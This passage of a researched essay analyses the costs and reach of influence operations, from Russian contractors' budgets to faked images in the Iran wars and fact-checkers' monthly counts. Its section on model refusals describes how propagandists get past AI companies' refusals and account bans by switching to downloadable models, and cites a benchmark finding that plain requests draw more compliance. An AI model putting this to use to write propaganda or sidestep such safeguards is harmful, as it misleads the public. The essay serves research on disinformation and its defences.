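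Its method of distribution was much older. The operators emailed media organisations and fact-checkers, pointed them to the fakes and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a real outlet would show the material, even with "FAKE" stamped across it. They did not use AI to write the emails. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024, while CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports just over 700 emails. The two figures are consistent if every email went to every recipient (700 × 240 = 168,000), so the larger one is probably a maximum.

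According to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers learned to recognise the emails as spam, and the campaign's effect on them faded. Many also passed examples to CheckFirst, which was studying the campaign. The operators also hired networks to spread the material on X, according to CheckFirst.

The campaign was still running in August 2026. On the 18th it published six videos about Sweden's election under the names of six news organisations, including *Dagens Nyheter*, *Der Spiegel* and AFP, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. Sweden's public broadcaster reported on them the next day.

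### The rest of the budget

Musser estimates only the cost of making content, and says that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more. This limits how much cheaper content can reduce the total cost of a campaign. For example, if content takes a fifth of the budget and distribution takes the rest, a 70% fall in the cost of content reduces the total by 14% (0.2 × 0.7). If the operator puts the savings into distribution, spending on it rises by 17.5%.

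Total spending may not fall, because operators may respond to cheaper content by making more of it. Suppose the same campaign starts with a budget of $100,000, including $20,000 for content, and increases its output to 2.4 times the original level, as DCWeekly did. At the new prices, its content costs $14,400. If its existing accounts can distribute the extra material at no added cost, the total is $94,400. If each item needs as much promotion as before, distribution rises from $80,000 to $192,000 and the total more than doubles, to $206,400. A government that wants more attention may be willing to pay that.

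Leaks give an idea of real budgets. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) reports that the Russian state allotted 6.5 billion roubles (€67 million) in 2022 to Dialog, an organisation that produces and spreads propaganda inside Russia. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes a Russian influence network, known as the Company, that worked in Africa and Latin America with a budget of nearly $7.3 million for ten months of 2024. That budget also covered political consulting. A campaign by the Israeli marketing firm Stoic reportedly cost $2 million, according to Indicator. These totals do not show what share went on content.

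Some of Dialog's work shows how small that share can be. Meduza's *We thought we'd return the favor* (2024) describes a 2023 document about a campaign to persuade critics of the government to vote. Dialog took clips from an old interview by Yuri Dud, a popular YouTuber whom the state had declared a "foreign agent", and added captions such as "Dud recommends". It then paid for targeted advertising to show the clips only to people critical of the government. Somebody else had made the footage, so nearly all the cost must have been in choosing and reaching the audience.

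The best-documented contractor is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the Doppelgänger campaign, which imitated the websites of Western newspapers. The agency used Meta's advertising system to spread its material, according to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025). Leaked records obtained by VSquare list 39,899 pieces of content for the first four months of 2024, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics. The records also include a claim of 33.9 million comments, or about 850 per piece. According to Euromaidan Press, 24 employees worked solely on monitoring opinion leaders in six languages.

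AI might save such a company roughly $27,000 a month. If each of those videos and graphics took four hours to make by hand, they would have kept about 45 people busy full-time. At Musser's middle wage, that labor would cost about $39,000 a month, which AI is assumed to cut by 70%. Both the hours and the wage could easily be wrong, since many of the videos may have been quick edits of existing footage, and cartoonists probably earn more than people who write comments. A saving of this size would still matter to a contractor, but it is small compared with the more than €5 million a month the Russian state was giving Dialog.

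The savings may not reach the government. The agency worked to quotas, such as 180 memes and 60 cartoons for one project aimed at Germany and France. A contractor that meets its quota with fewer artists can keep the difference as profit. If it does, the government pays the same as before for the same number of pictures. In-house propagandists may have less reason than contractors to economise, and Musser speculates that a department whose standing depends on the size of its staff might even resist the technology.

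Quotas reward output, whether or not anyone sees it. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the agency and concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the agency had used its opponents' countermeasures to strengthen its own position. Its production figures may also be exaggerated, because it had reason to impress its clients. AI may be most useful to a company like this for producing more material to list in its reports.

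### When a model refuses

AI companies can make propaganda more expensive by training their models to refuse to write it and by closing the accounts of people who ask for it. In Musser's model, refusals lower the share of attempts that produce a usable post. Closing an account forces the propagandist to open a new one, which Musser estimates takes an employee half an hour to two hours and costs $6.84 on average. A company that catches one request in 1,000 therefore adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of each attempt, and one that catches one in 100 adds about seven cents. It would have to catch about one in 25 to make writing by hand the cheaper option again, assuming that 75% of the model's posts are usable.

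Monitoring commercial models adds less to a propagandist's costs when the propagandist can download an open model and run it without supervision. Without that alternative, perfect monitoring could add anything from less than $1 million to roughly $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts, depending on how reliable the commercial model is. If an open model is 90% as reliable as the commercial one, Musser's estimate drops to less than $250,000, because the propagandist switches once evading the monitors costs more than using a slightly worse model.

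By 2026 there were plenty of alternatives. *InfoOps Bench* asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from state media, and counted how often they produced the claim at full strength or made it worse. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 44.5%. Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, did so 78% of the time, and the French company Mistral's small Ministral models about 90%. Plain requests worked better than elaborate ones. If every such post were usable, one from Haiku would cost about $0.93 at the prices in the table above, twice as much as one written by hand, and one from the largest Ministral about nine cents. Haiku's refusals would protect Anthropic's reputation, but would delay a propagandist only as long as it takes to switch models. The test covered only English text, and whether a model will write a post is weak evidence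 of whether it would draw a picture.

Figures for image requests are harder to interpret. In the month before the 2024 American election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of politicians, and Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests in all, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). Most of these requests probably came from ordinary users, and nobody knows how many people then tried another tool.

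A state has little reason to build its own model. Musser calculates that adapting an open model for $600 pays off after roughly 130,000 posts, while training one from scratch for $4.6 million would take about 410 million. By one well-known estimate, the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and none alone would recover the cost of training a model. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose work aligns closely with the government's interests, built its invented personas with an open model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. GoLaxy denies this, and Axios could not verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*).

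Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest or safest tool. DCWeekly used OpenAI's model, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that Spamouflage, a large pro-China network, almost certainly made its artificial newsreaders with the British company Synthesia's platform. Musser suspects that many operators care more about ease of use than price. Operators who use commercial tools are easier to catch because the companies have records of their customers. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta both acted against Stoic's accounts. Monitoring may therefore expose propagandists more than it raises their costs.

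### What cheaper content makes possible

For some uses of AI, there is no sensible way to price doing the same thing by hand. In the case of the faked flag videos from Ukraine, Musser's w/L, the human cost per item, would have to include the lives of the soldiers who would otherwise have planted the flag. The price of a video model is irrelevant by comparison.

Translation is a more ordinary example. A campaign in six languages used to need writers who knew them well enough to pass as locals, and Musser notes that clumsy idioms have often exposed operations. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and ran fake fact-checking sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. The Social Design Agency's plan for 2026, which Khodorkovsky published in translation in *Projects 2026*, includes false think tanks in English, German, French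 and Spanish. Each was to publish 50 reworked reports and summaries a month. These are the agency's own targets, and reaching them would not require AI, but a model could do most of the rewriting.

An investigator at the security firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI had also lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence operations. This could matter more than any savings for established agencies, because a government that could never have staffed a troll farm may be able to afford a small contractor. Graphika quotes Sadek as saying that perhaps a single person "pressing buttons" can now create all of a campaign's content.

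Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed campaigns from Russia, China and elsewhere and found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but quality stayed low and few real users responded. They describe stiff newsreaders, broken text and headlines that still contained the prompt. But researchers can study only the campaigns they have detected, and careless ones are the easiest to detect, so a network that used AI well might not appear in their report.

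Some operators now appear to put the savings into quality. Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X roughly halved their posts between 2024 and 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, which reports an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies. Over the same period they used more images and more languages. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* says the operators were trying to stand out among masses of AI material and avoid the platforms' bot detection. The company used machine learning to pick out the accounts, so part of the change could reflect which accounts its software recognises. If the finding holds, these operators decided that posting far more would not help them, even though they could have done so for the same money.

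## How manipulated pictures reach an audience

A government can show pictures in a press it controls, supply them to foreign news agencies, or post them on platforms somebody else owns. The two recent wars over Iran provide examples of all three. Israel started the first on 13 June 2025, and it lasted twelve days. The United States and Israel started the second on 28 February 2026.

### A press the state controls

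Iranian state media have almost no competition at home while the government keeps the internet off. The web company Cloudflare measured a 98% fall in Iranian internet traffic on 28 February 2026 compared with the week before, according to Lahiri's *Iran’s state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*. The shutdown lasted more than a month, and the authorities let only licensed photographers take pictures of the strikes and the damage, according to ASL19's *Iran's Information War*. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that internet access would go to "those who can carry our voice further", Tuquero (2026) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

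A state in this position can mislead people just by withholding pictures. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) quotes a man in Tehran who got back online on 21 June 2025, after a shorter shutdown. He wrote that Israel "has nothing to do with us", and joked that if the clerics didn't kill him, Israel wouldn't either. Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family in his neighbourhood. State news had played down the bombing, and he seems to have accepted this account although he clearly disliked the government. Israel's talk of precision strikes may also have reassured him.

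State media also built up a false story over several days. Within a day of Israel's first strikes, Press TV, the state's English-language channel, reported that Iran had shot down two Israeli F-35 fighters. Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once* reports that the article cited an army statement, but its link to the statement led back to the same article. The story then grew to include more aircraft, captured pilots and a promise to broadcast their confessions live.

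State television showed a photograph of the wreckage. In *The First AI War*, Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, judges the photograph to be AI-generated, noting that the grass around the crash site was undamaged and the Star of David was in the wrong place. Officials kept repeating the claim until 10 July, when state television withdrew it and called it a "Zionist psychological operation". The news agencies Fars and Nour News and the newspaper Shargh also published a compilation, "Tel Aviv Before and After the War with Iran", in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated. Factnameh gives no audience figures for the broadcasts or the compilation.

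People may distrust a picture even when a controlled press ensures that they see it. In 2026, users of Persian-language social media accused the Iranian authorities of staging photographs of injured civilians with actors and make-up. Factnameh found no evidence of this, but the government had staged media about deaths before. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that opposition accounts abroad also dismissed as AI-generated a genuine photograph of children's graves posted by Iran's foreign minister.

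A state can easily publish in foreign languages, but it can't make people abroad read what it publishes. Graphika studied nearly 58,000 articles from six Iranian state-aligned outlets and found that the share in Persian fell from 86% before the June 2025 war to 61% after it. The share in English rose from 4% to 12%, and the share in Spanish from 3% to 15%.

### Supplying foreign newsrooms

A foreign news agency can bring a picture to people who would never visit an Iranian website. Photographs often pass through several agencies, each relying on the one before. Kaptur's *A question of trust* describes a chain in which the first agency vouches for the photographer, the second agency for the first, and the newspaper for the second.

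This arrangement failed in early 2026. The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to Abaca Press in France, which passed them on to other agencies' databases. *Der Spiegel* got several through German agencies, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL got three through ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran in early March because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. The German broadcaster DW, which employs Baig and Kietzmann, had also used SalamPix pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* names eight more affected German news organisations.

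Some of the faults were obvious at full size. In a street scene that supposedly showed a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall was not in any language. But DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 146 people working eight-hour shifts every day. German law generally lets newsrooms rely on material from established agencies, partly because newsrooms could not check it all themselves.

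It is unclear whether this was state propaganda. The published accounts do not show that the Iranian government controlled SalamPix, and some of the pictures would have embarrassed the government. One AI-generated image, for example, supposedly showed a member of the security forces firing at protesters in Tehran on 8 January 2026. A photo agency that wants sales has reason to invent dramatic pictures, whichever side they help.

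A supplier can distribute manipulated pictures for years, but it depends on its reputation and can lose all its customers after a single discovery. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or told their clients to stop using its pictures, and DW deleted everything it had published from SalamPix. DW then checked older SalamPix pictures and found signs of AI in one from November 2022.

Governments can also reach newsrooms through officials whose statements are newsworthy. The fake video of the strike on Evin Prison, which a covert network had posted on 23 June 2025, also appeared on the X account of Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar. *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German channel ARD used or mentioned the clip and later deleted it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The bushes beside the gate were bare even though it was June, and the makers had probably animated a winter photograph that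 was already online by 2023.

Israel really had bombed the prison, which gave editors a reason to believe the clip. Iranian state media benefited from similar circumstances on 15 June 2025, when they circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike was real, and the video made headlines around the world. Alimardani and Gregory report that some forensic specialists found signs of AI in it, while BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. Newsrooms treated the video as breaking news long before anyone could determine whether it was faked, and the question is still unresolved.

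### Posting on somebody else's platform

On X, TikTok or Instagram, a government can publish without persuading an editor, but the company that owns the platform decides how many people see the post. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state, used X this way in both wars. In June 2025 it posted an aerial video of a ruined city with the false caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced the video to an Arabic-language TikTok account that makes AI scenes of destruction as fantasy. The post stayed up after users attached a correction.

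Factnameh gives no view count for this post. BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content* reports that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found three AI videos from that war with more than 100 million combined views across several platforms.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the second war, the *Tehran Times* posted two satellite images, which it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The first was a real Google Earth image from February 2025, and the second was an AI-altered version of it, with the cars still parked in the same places. A month later, the post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). An AFP report in the *Taipei Times* (2026) gives the picture's total views as millions, presumably counting copies on other accounts.

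The base was actually in Bahrain. Iran had hit it, and genuine satellite images later showed the damage, so a real picture would have served the newspaper nearly as well. But commercial satellite companies were restricting access to their sharpest images to keep anyone from using them to choose targets, and an editor with an AI tool could make a picture without waiting for a real one.

On the same day, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated image of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to a real event, the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Officials said more than 170 people died there, most of them children, and early investigations found the United States was probably responsible. Tuquero gives no view count for the post.

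Old footage spread at least as well. One post on X presented footage of Iran's October 2024 attack on Tel Aviv as ballistic missiles over Dubai and drew more than four million views, Lahiri reports. Other users passed off the crash of an Indian fighter at the Dubai air show in November 2025 as the shooting-down of an American F-16. Factnameh also found scenes from the military video game *Arma 3*, though Lahiri does not say who posted them or how many people watched. An official Iranian broadcast presented a video as showing more than 40 foreign tankers waiting for permission to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but tracking data identified the ship in the video as an empty Iranian tanker at anchor.

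Explosive Media's Lego-style animations, which began on 7 March 2026, reached many more people than these posts. RRM Canada could count an audience of 83 million in March, but thinks the total was probably about 200 million because platforms kept deleting copies. It sometimes describes the 83 million as users and sometimes as views, so a person who watched three videos may count once or three times.

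The animations got more views on TikTok than on any other platform. State media's early help mattered little after the first day, but Western news organisations gave the animations more publicity. The British channel GB News posted one on TikTok, and the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times* all covered them. Editors could show the videos without risk of being fooled, because nobody would mistake plastic figures for war footage.

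A platform can still close an account. According to Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026), YouTube suspended Explosive Media in April, citing violent content. The group's accounts elsewhere stayed up, and imitators were making similar videos. In an interview that China's state broadcaster CGTN posted on 30 November, one of the makers again said the group was independent. Gooya News reports that he said the group's income came from music sales and licences, and also claimed that a member of the US military sends it part of his salary. There is no evidence for the last claim.

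### Forty-one accounts and a billion views

Outside researchers' largest count of views is for accounts that nobody has tied to a government. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, covers two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X from 28 February to 27 March 2026. ISD named them BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

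| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views in the month | More than 772 million | More than 370 million |
| Likes | More than 14 million | 1.5 million |
| Share of the accounts' reposts that came from inside the network | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South and Southeast Asia |
| Most viewed post | A list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz | A rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead |

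The 82% and 91% figures describe what the accounts chose to repost, not how much of their audience came from within the networks. Posts by BRICS4CLICKS received more than three million reposts, and 23 accounts could hardly have made more than a small share of them.

The accounts' own followers probably don't explain the reach either, because BRICS4CLICKS averaged 27.6 million views a day with slightly under a million followers in total. Every follower would have had to see about 28 of its posts daily. ISD thinks most of the reach came from X's "For You" feed, in which software picks posts for each user, and from large accounts that joined in. Such feeds favour posts that people react to, so a burst of reposts from a dozen friendly accounts can help a post reach strangers. Accounts with more than 500,000 followers reposted, quoted or replied to BRICS4CLICKS about 100 times.

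ISD's analysts repeatedly saw the networks' posts in their own X feeds, which ISD cites as evidence that the feed helped spread them. This is limited evidence, because the feed adapts to what each user looks at, and these analysts were looking at war propaganda. Only X has the records needed to determine how many of the views came from recommendations.

The networks also bought blue ticks on X to look credible. X sells the tick with its Premium subscription, but before 2022 it gave ticks free to accounts whose identity it had checked, and many people still take them as a sign that an account is genuine. All 18 Verified4War accounts had one, and nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had bought theirs since February. The accounts then took names that sounded like news outlets or armed forces, such as "China News" and "USA ARMY NEWS". The account at the centre of Verified4War, "Times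 of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021 and drew about 40% of the network's views.

ISD found no proof that a state controlled either network. Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia and a Russian ambassador shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, but governments often share material they like. ISD could not tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause. The accounts' locations are also uncertain, because software that reroutes a connection can disguise them. The evidence supports calling both networks pro-Iranian, but not state-linked.

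Much of what the two networks posted was not AI-made. One of the most successful AI items, a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, was labelled as AI-generated and drew more than 11 million views. Unlabelled AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets also drew millions. But each network's most viewed post had more than 16 million views, and neither post depended on a fabricated battle scene. Posts spreading a rumour that Netanyahu had died brought Verified4War more than 43 million views.

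ISD's caveats are easily lost when others repeat its figure. RRM Canada says ISD's experts estimated that Iran's "AI-driven operations" drew more than a billion views in the war's first month. If this refers to the same study, RRM Canada has attributed two networks of unknown ownership to Iran and treated all their posts as AI-generated.

### The White House's montages

The American government published under its own name, to followers it already had, and friendly accounts spread the results. In the first days of the war the White House began posting short videos that mixed real air strikes with entertainment. Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several of them:

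- One opens with a scene from the video game *Call of Duty* and shows the game's score for a kill after each explosion. It had more than 58 million views by 9 March, and the White House later took it down.
- A 38-second TikTok video from 3 March, captioned "OPERATION EPIC FURY", sets bombers and explosions to a version of the song "Macarena". It had more than 18 million views.
- A 14-second clip alternates explosions with the cartoon character SpongeBob asking "Wanna see me do it again?" It had more than nine million.

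A fourth video cuts between strikes and scenes from films such as *Iron Man*, *Gladiator* and *Top Gun*. It had 64 million views on X by 19 March (Landers, 2026, *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war*). Other videos used American football tackles and baseball home runs.

Like the Lego animations, the montages contain obvious fiction, and nobody would think that Iron Man had bombed Iran. But one video was captioned "Epic Fury", the name of the campaign against Iran, and Reuters established that some of its shots of aircraft were older stock footage. This is recaptioning, as with the Iranian tanker, but it is milder because the United States did use such aircraft, whereas Iran had not stopped 40 foreign ships.

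The montages' omissions matter more. Roger Stahl, who studies war and popular culture at the University of Georgia, told Landers that the montages contain no human beings. By 19 March the war had killed the children in Minab and 13 American service members, and wounded nearly 200 more service members. Gun cameras show buildings from far above, so an editor can select striking footage without having to cut out any bodies.

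The White House said it was highlighting the military's success and would keep doing so. It told Landers the videos were a modern way to reach younger audiences. In July Trump was still posting videos of explosions across Iran during new strikes, according to Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026).

The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that White House videos had generated more than two billion impressions "over the past few days". IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* notes that this was the White House's own figure and that nobody had audited it. (The headline calls the videos AI propaganda, but the ones the article describes are spliced from existing footage.) The four videos above have about 149 million views in total, or about 7% of the two billion claimed. The rest could have come from other videos,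 from copies, or from counting every appearance of a post on a screen, but the White House did not explain how it reached the total.

### Fabricating for money

Many of the people who spread false pictures of the war did not work for any government. X pays some users according to how much attention their posts attract. Timothy Graham, who studies digital media at the Queensland University of Technology, told the BBC that users need a Premium subscription and five million impressions in three months to qualify. He estimated that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users.

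His estimate suggests a modest income, although he called viral AI content "a money printer". Applied to all 1.14 billion views in ISD's study, the estimate gives between $9,100 and $13,700 for the month, or roughly $220 to $330 per account. The real amount would be lower because many viewers were not verified users. ISD also did not establish that any of the accounts took part in the scheme. Still, $200 a month is worth having in some of the countries where the accounts appear to be based, and one person can run several accounts. Making the pictures costs almost nothing, so even small payments can make fabrication worthwhile.

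These payments give people a reason to make fakes even if they don't care who wins. A dramatic fake earns money as soon as people look at it, and its maker keeps the money even if someone posts a correction the next day. An Iranian official who wants to show Tel Aviv in ruins may therefore find that a stranger has already made the video, as the *Tehran Times* did in 2025.

In the first week of the war, X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading such AI videos were trying to make money from the scheme. X does not publish how many accounts it pays or how much they earn, so outsiders can't check this. The company said it would suspend users from the scheme if they posted AI videos of armed conflict without a label. The suspension lasts 90 days, according to an analysis by Brookings, an American think tank, which points out two weaknesses. X relies partly on data embedded in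 the file, which people can remove, and partly on corrections by volunteers, which seldom get enough votes to appear. The rule also covers only AI videos, so users can still earn money from old footage with a false caption.

### What a view counts

Platforms usually count a view as soon as a post appears on a screen or a clip begins to play, and they count impressions in a similar way. Both figures can include the same person many times, and both include people who scrolled past, people who watched in disgust and automated accounts.

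A clip's view count doesn't show how many people it persuaded. Suppose a propaganda clip has ten million views and the average viewer sees it four times, so it reaches 2.5 million people. If 60% of them already agree with its message, one million are left to persuade. If one in 100 of those changes their mind, the clip has persuaded 10,000 people. Only the first figure comes from the view count, and the rest are guesses. The clip might also have put some people off.

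Likes are slightly more informative than views because someone has to press a button. The two networks ISD studied collected about 16 million likes, or 1.4 for every 100 views. But people mostly like things they already agree with or find funny. Verified4War posted questions such as "do you stand with Iran", and at least five drew more than 1,000 replies, which ISD considers a possible sign of automation.

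View counts don't measure whether the videos persuaded anyone. In March, while the White House videos were drawing tens of millions of views, 56% of Americans opposed military action in Iran, according to a PBS News/NPR/Marist poll that Landers cites. The videos may still have worked, since opposition might have been higher without them. Finding out would require comparing similar people who had and had not seen them, as the US Army did with Capra's films.

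The White House may not have been aiming to change minds about the war. Leavitt said people were talking about its success "and that's exactly the point", and Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026) judged that the videos had worked exactly as intended, by projecting strength and causing shock. Stahl suspects the purpose was to distract people from fuel prices and casualties. If a government mainly wants to fill people's screens, view counts measure part of its success, but they don't show whether the videos distracted anyone from fuel prices or casualties.

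### Producing much and reaching few

Most covert operations fall far short of these numbers. A 2021 study co-written by Mahsa Alimardani examined more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian influence operations between 2008 and 2020. The operations aimed mainly at the Arab world, and more than 86% of their Arabic tweets received no interaction, Tuquero reports. Some people may have read those tweets without reacting, but an operation needs reactions if it wants others to spread its message. To get its fakes noticed, Operation Overload had to email them to journalists.

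Covert accounts usually have to build an audience from nothing under a false name, and they can lose it suddenly. Researchers at Clemson University identified about 60 accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had posed as Latina women in Texas or as people from the British Isles. The accounts had posted about subjects such as immigration and Scottish independence, then switched to supporting the Iranian government after 28 February 2026. In March, Meta said it had removed another Iran-linked operation, which had 294 Instagram accounts and used fake personas, including an Albanian cartoonist.

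The probably Israeli network behind the Evin video also struggled to attract viewers, even with more ambitious material. In August 2025 its accounts shared an AI-generated music video in which three well-known Iranian singers, all former prisoners, appeared to perform a protest anthem together. The makers had rewritten the lyrics as a call for revolution. The operators posted the link in discussion groups on X with more than 15,000 members. When Fittarelli and colleagues published their report two months later, the video had 466 views.

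## Whether synthetic pictures are replacing older methods

False pictures of the Iran wars came from generative models, video games and old news footage, and each kind reached an audience. Nobody can count every false picture in circulation, so the best evidence on whether AI is replacing the older methods comes from fact-checkers, who publish an article on each false claim they investigate. Their records show synthetic media growing quickly from almost nothing at the start of 2023, but they don't show the older methods disappearing.

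### The monthly counts

A team led by Google researchers published AMMeBa, the main historical count of misleading pictures, in 2024. Its raters worked from a collection of more than 135,000 fact-checks, the oldest from 1995, and recorded how each picture misled. AI-generated images were rare until early 2023, when they began to multiply. Public alarm about them had begun well before then. When the count ended in November 2023, simple methods still accounted for the majority, mainly the use of real pictures in a false context.

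The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded fact-checking network, has published monthly figures since then. Its coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory committee, that EDMO sends its members a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation they detected. Between 31 and 38 organisations answered in each of the months below. EDMO adds up their articles and reports how many concern content made or altered with AI.

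That share reached 10% in June 2025, a record at the time. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) attributes the rise to the twelve-day war and reports that AI videos of it were the month's most widespread false content. By October the share was 12%, and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) predicted further growth. The share rose to 20% in January 2026 and was 20% again in March, the first full month of the second war, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026).

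| EDMO's figures for | Fact-checks | On AI content | Share | Some subjects of the AI fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | Twelve-day war |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | Louvre theft, Hurricane Melissa |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | Surrendering Ukrainian soldiers |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | Farmers' protests, Christmas markets |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | Venezuela, protests in Iran and the United States |
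| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | Winter Olympics, Epstein files |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | War on Iran |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% | Moon mission, war on Iran |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% | War in Ukraine, immigration |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | Football World Cup |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | Ukrainian conscription, floods in Nepal and Tibet |

The share of synthetic pictures was slightly lower in September 2026 than in December 2025, after another drop in August. It should have kept rising if synthetic pictures were steadily replacing other kinds.

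EDMO suggested that the share fell in April because there were few big crises and the Sora app closed. The app closed only on 26 April, so unless many users had already left, its closure explains little of that month's fall. It is a better explanation for May. But the share rose again in June without Sora, probably because of a craze for AI videos of supposed World Cup fans, many of them sexualised. The news seems to have affected the share more than the loss of one popular tool did.

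### What the percentages measure

EDMO's percentages are shares of all fact-checks, including those on claims that need no picture, such as a false story that a court in The Hague had recognised Crimea as Russian. The AI share among pictures and recordings alone must be higher. AMMeBa found that roughly 80% of recent false claims involved a picture or recording. If that still holds, the 20% AI share in March 2026 would be about 25% of the claims that included a picture or recording.

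Fact-checkers also don't draw their cases at random. They look for claims that are spreading, could do harm and can be settled with evidence. A video with a visible Sora logo is quick to settle, which may encourage them to cover it, or so obviously fake that they leave it alone. Suppose they are k times as likely to pick an AI fake as any other false claim, and AI is involved in a share s of all false claims. The share in their articles is then

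ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If synthetic pictures make up 20% of the fakes that fact-checkers record, their true share is 11% if fact-checkers are twice as likely to record a synthetic fake as one made by older methods, and 33% if they are half as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it may have changed over the period as fact-checkers acquired detection software or grew tired of AI slop.

The number of fact-checking articles also doesn't measure the number of fakes. Fact-checkers in eight countries covered the same false story about music lessons in Hamburg, for example, and a clip with ten million views can count the same as one with a thousand. Because fact-checkers have limited staff, an article about an AI video can take time away from checking an old photograph, so the AI share of articles can rise even if old photographs are as common as before. The most convincing fakes of any kind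 may never be counted.

The measured share of claims involving AI depends heavily on the sample and the definitions. For March 2026, ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 943 fact-checked claims from around the world, sorted into categories by an AI model. AI was involved in 313 of them (33%), compared with EDMO's 20% for the same month. Even so, the most common type of claim was old material in a new context.

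Other surveys focus on AI fakes and don't show what they are replacing. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa examined 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many fakes made without AI appeared in the same period. *What's the harm?* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a study in which the British fact-checkers Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 items made or altered with AI. People had seen these items tens of millions of times, but the study had no comparison group of fakes made without AI.

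None of these counts separates state propaganda from other material. EDMO's AI category includes Russian war propaganda, but also videos of dogs rescuing babies, which people make to earn advertising money. The EU diplomatic service's data on foreign manipulation come closer. They show AI in 27% of the incidents from 2025, but most of those incidents have no known government behind them.

Attribution was no easier during the Iran war. *The New York Times* found more than 110 different AI images and videos about the war in two weeks (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), a brief from an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, attributes most of the war's AI videos to networks linked to the Iranian government, but X blamed accounts seeking money. Both could be right if the networks made the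 videos and other people copied them for profit, but no public count separates the makers from the copiers.

### The old footage that remained

EDMO's figures for March 2026, the month with the most AI fakes, provide a rough test of whether such fakes are replacing older methods. Its members published 665 articles about the Iran war and 338 about AI content on any subject. Even if all 338 had been about the war, the other 327 war articles, or 49%, would have dealt with something other than AI content. The true share was higher because some of the AI articles covered other subjects, such as Hungary's election.

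The rest of the war articles covered purely verbal claims as well as misleading pictures, so the 49% isn't a share of images. But EDMO describes many old photographs passed off as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report from the war's first week, lists recycled images, video game footage and AI scenes. AFP's fact-checkers had already debunked several old videos that pro-Iranian accounts were using to exaggerate the damage.

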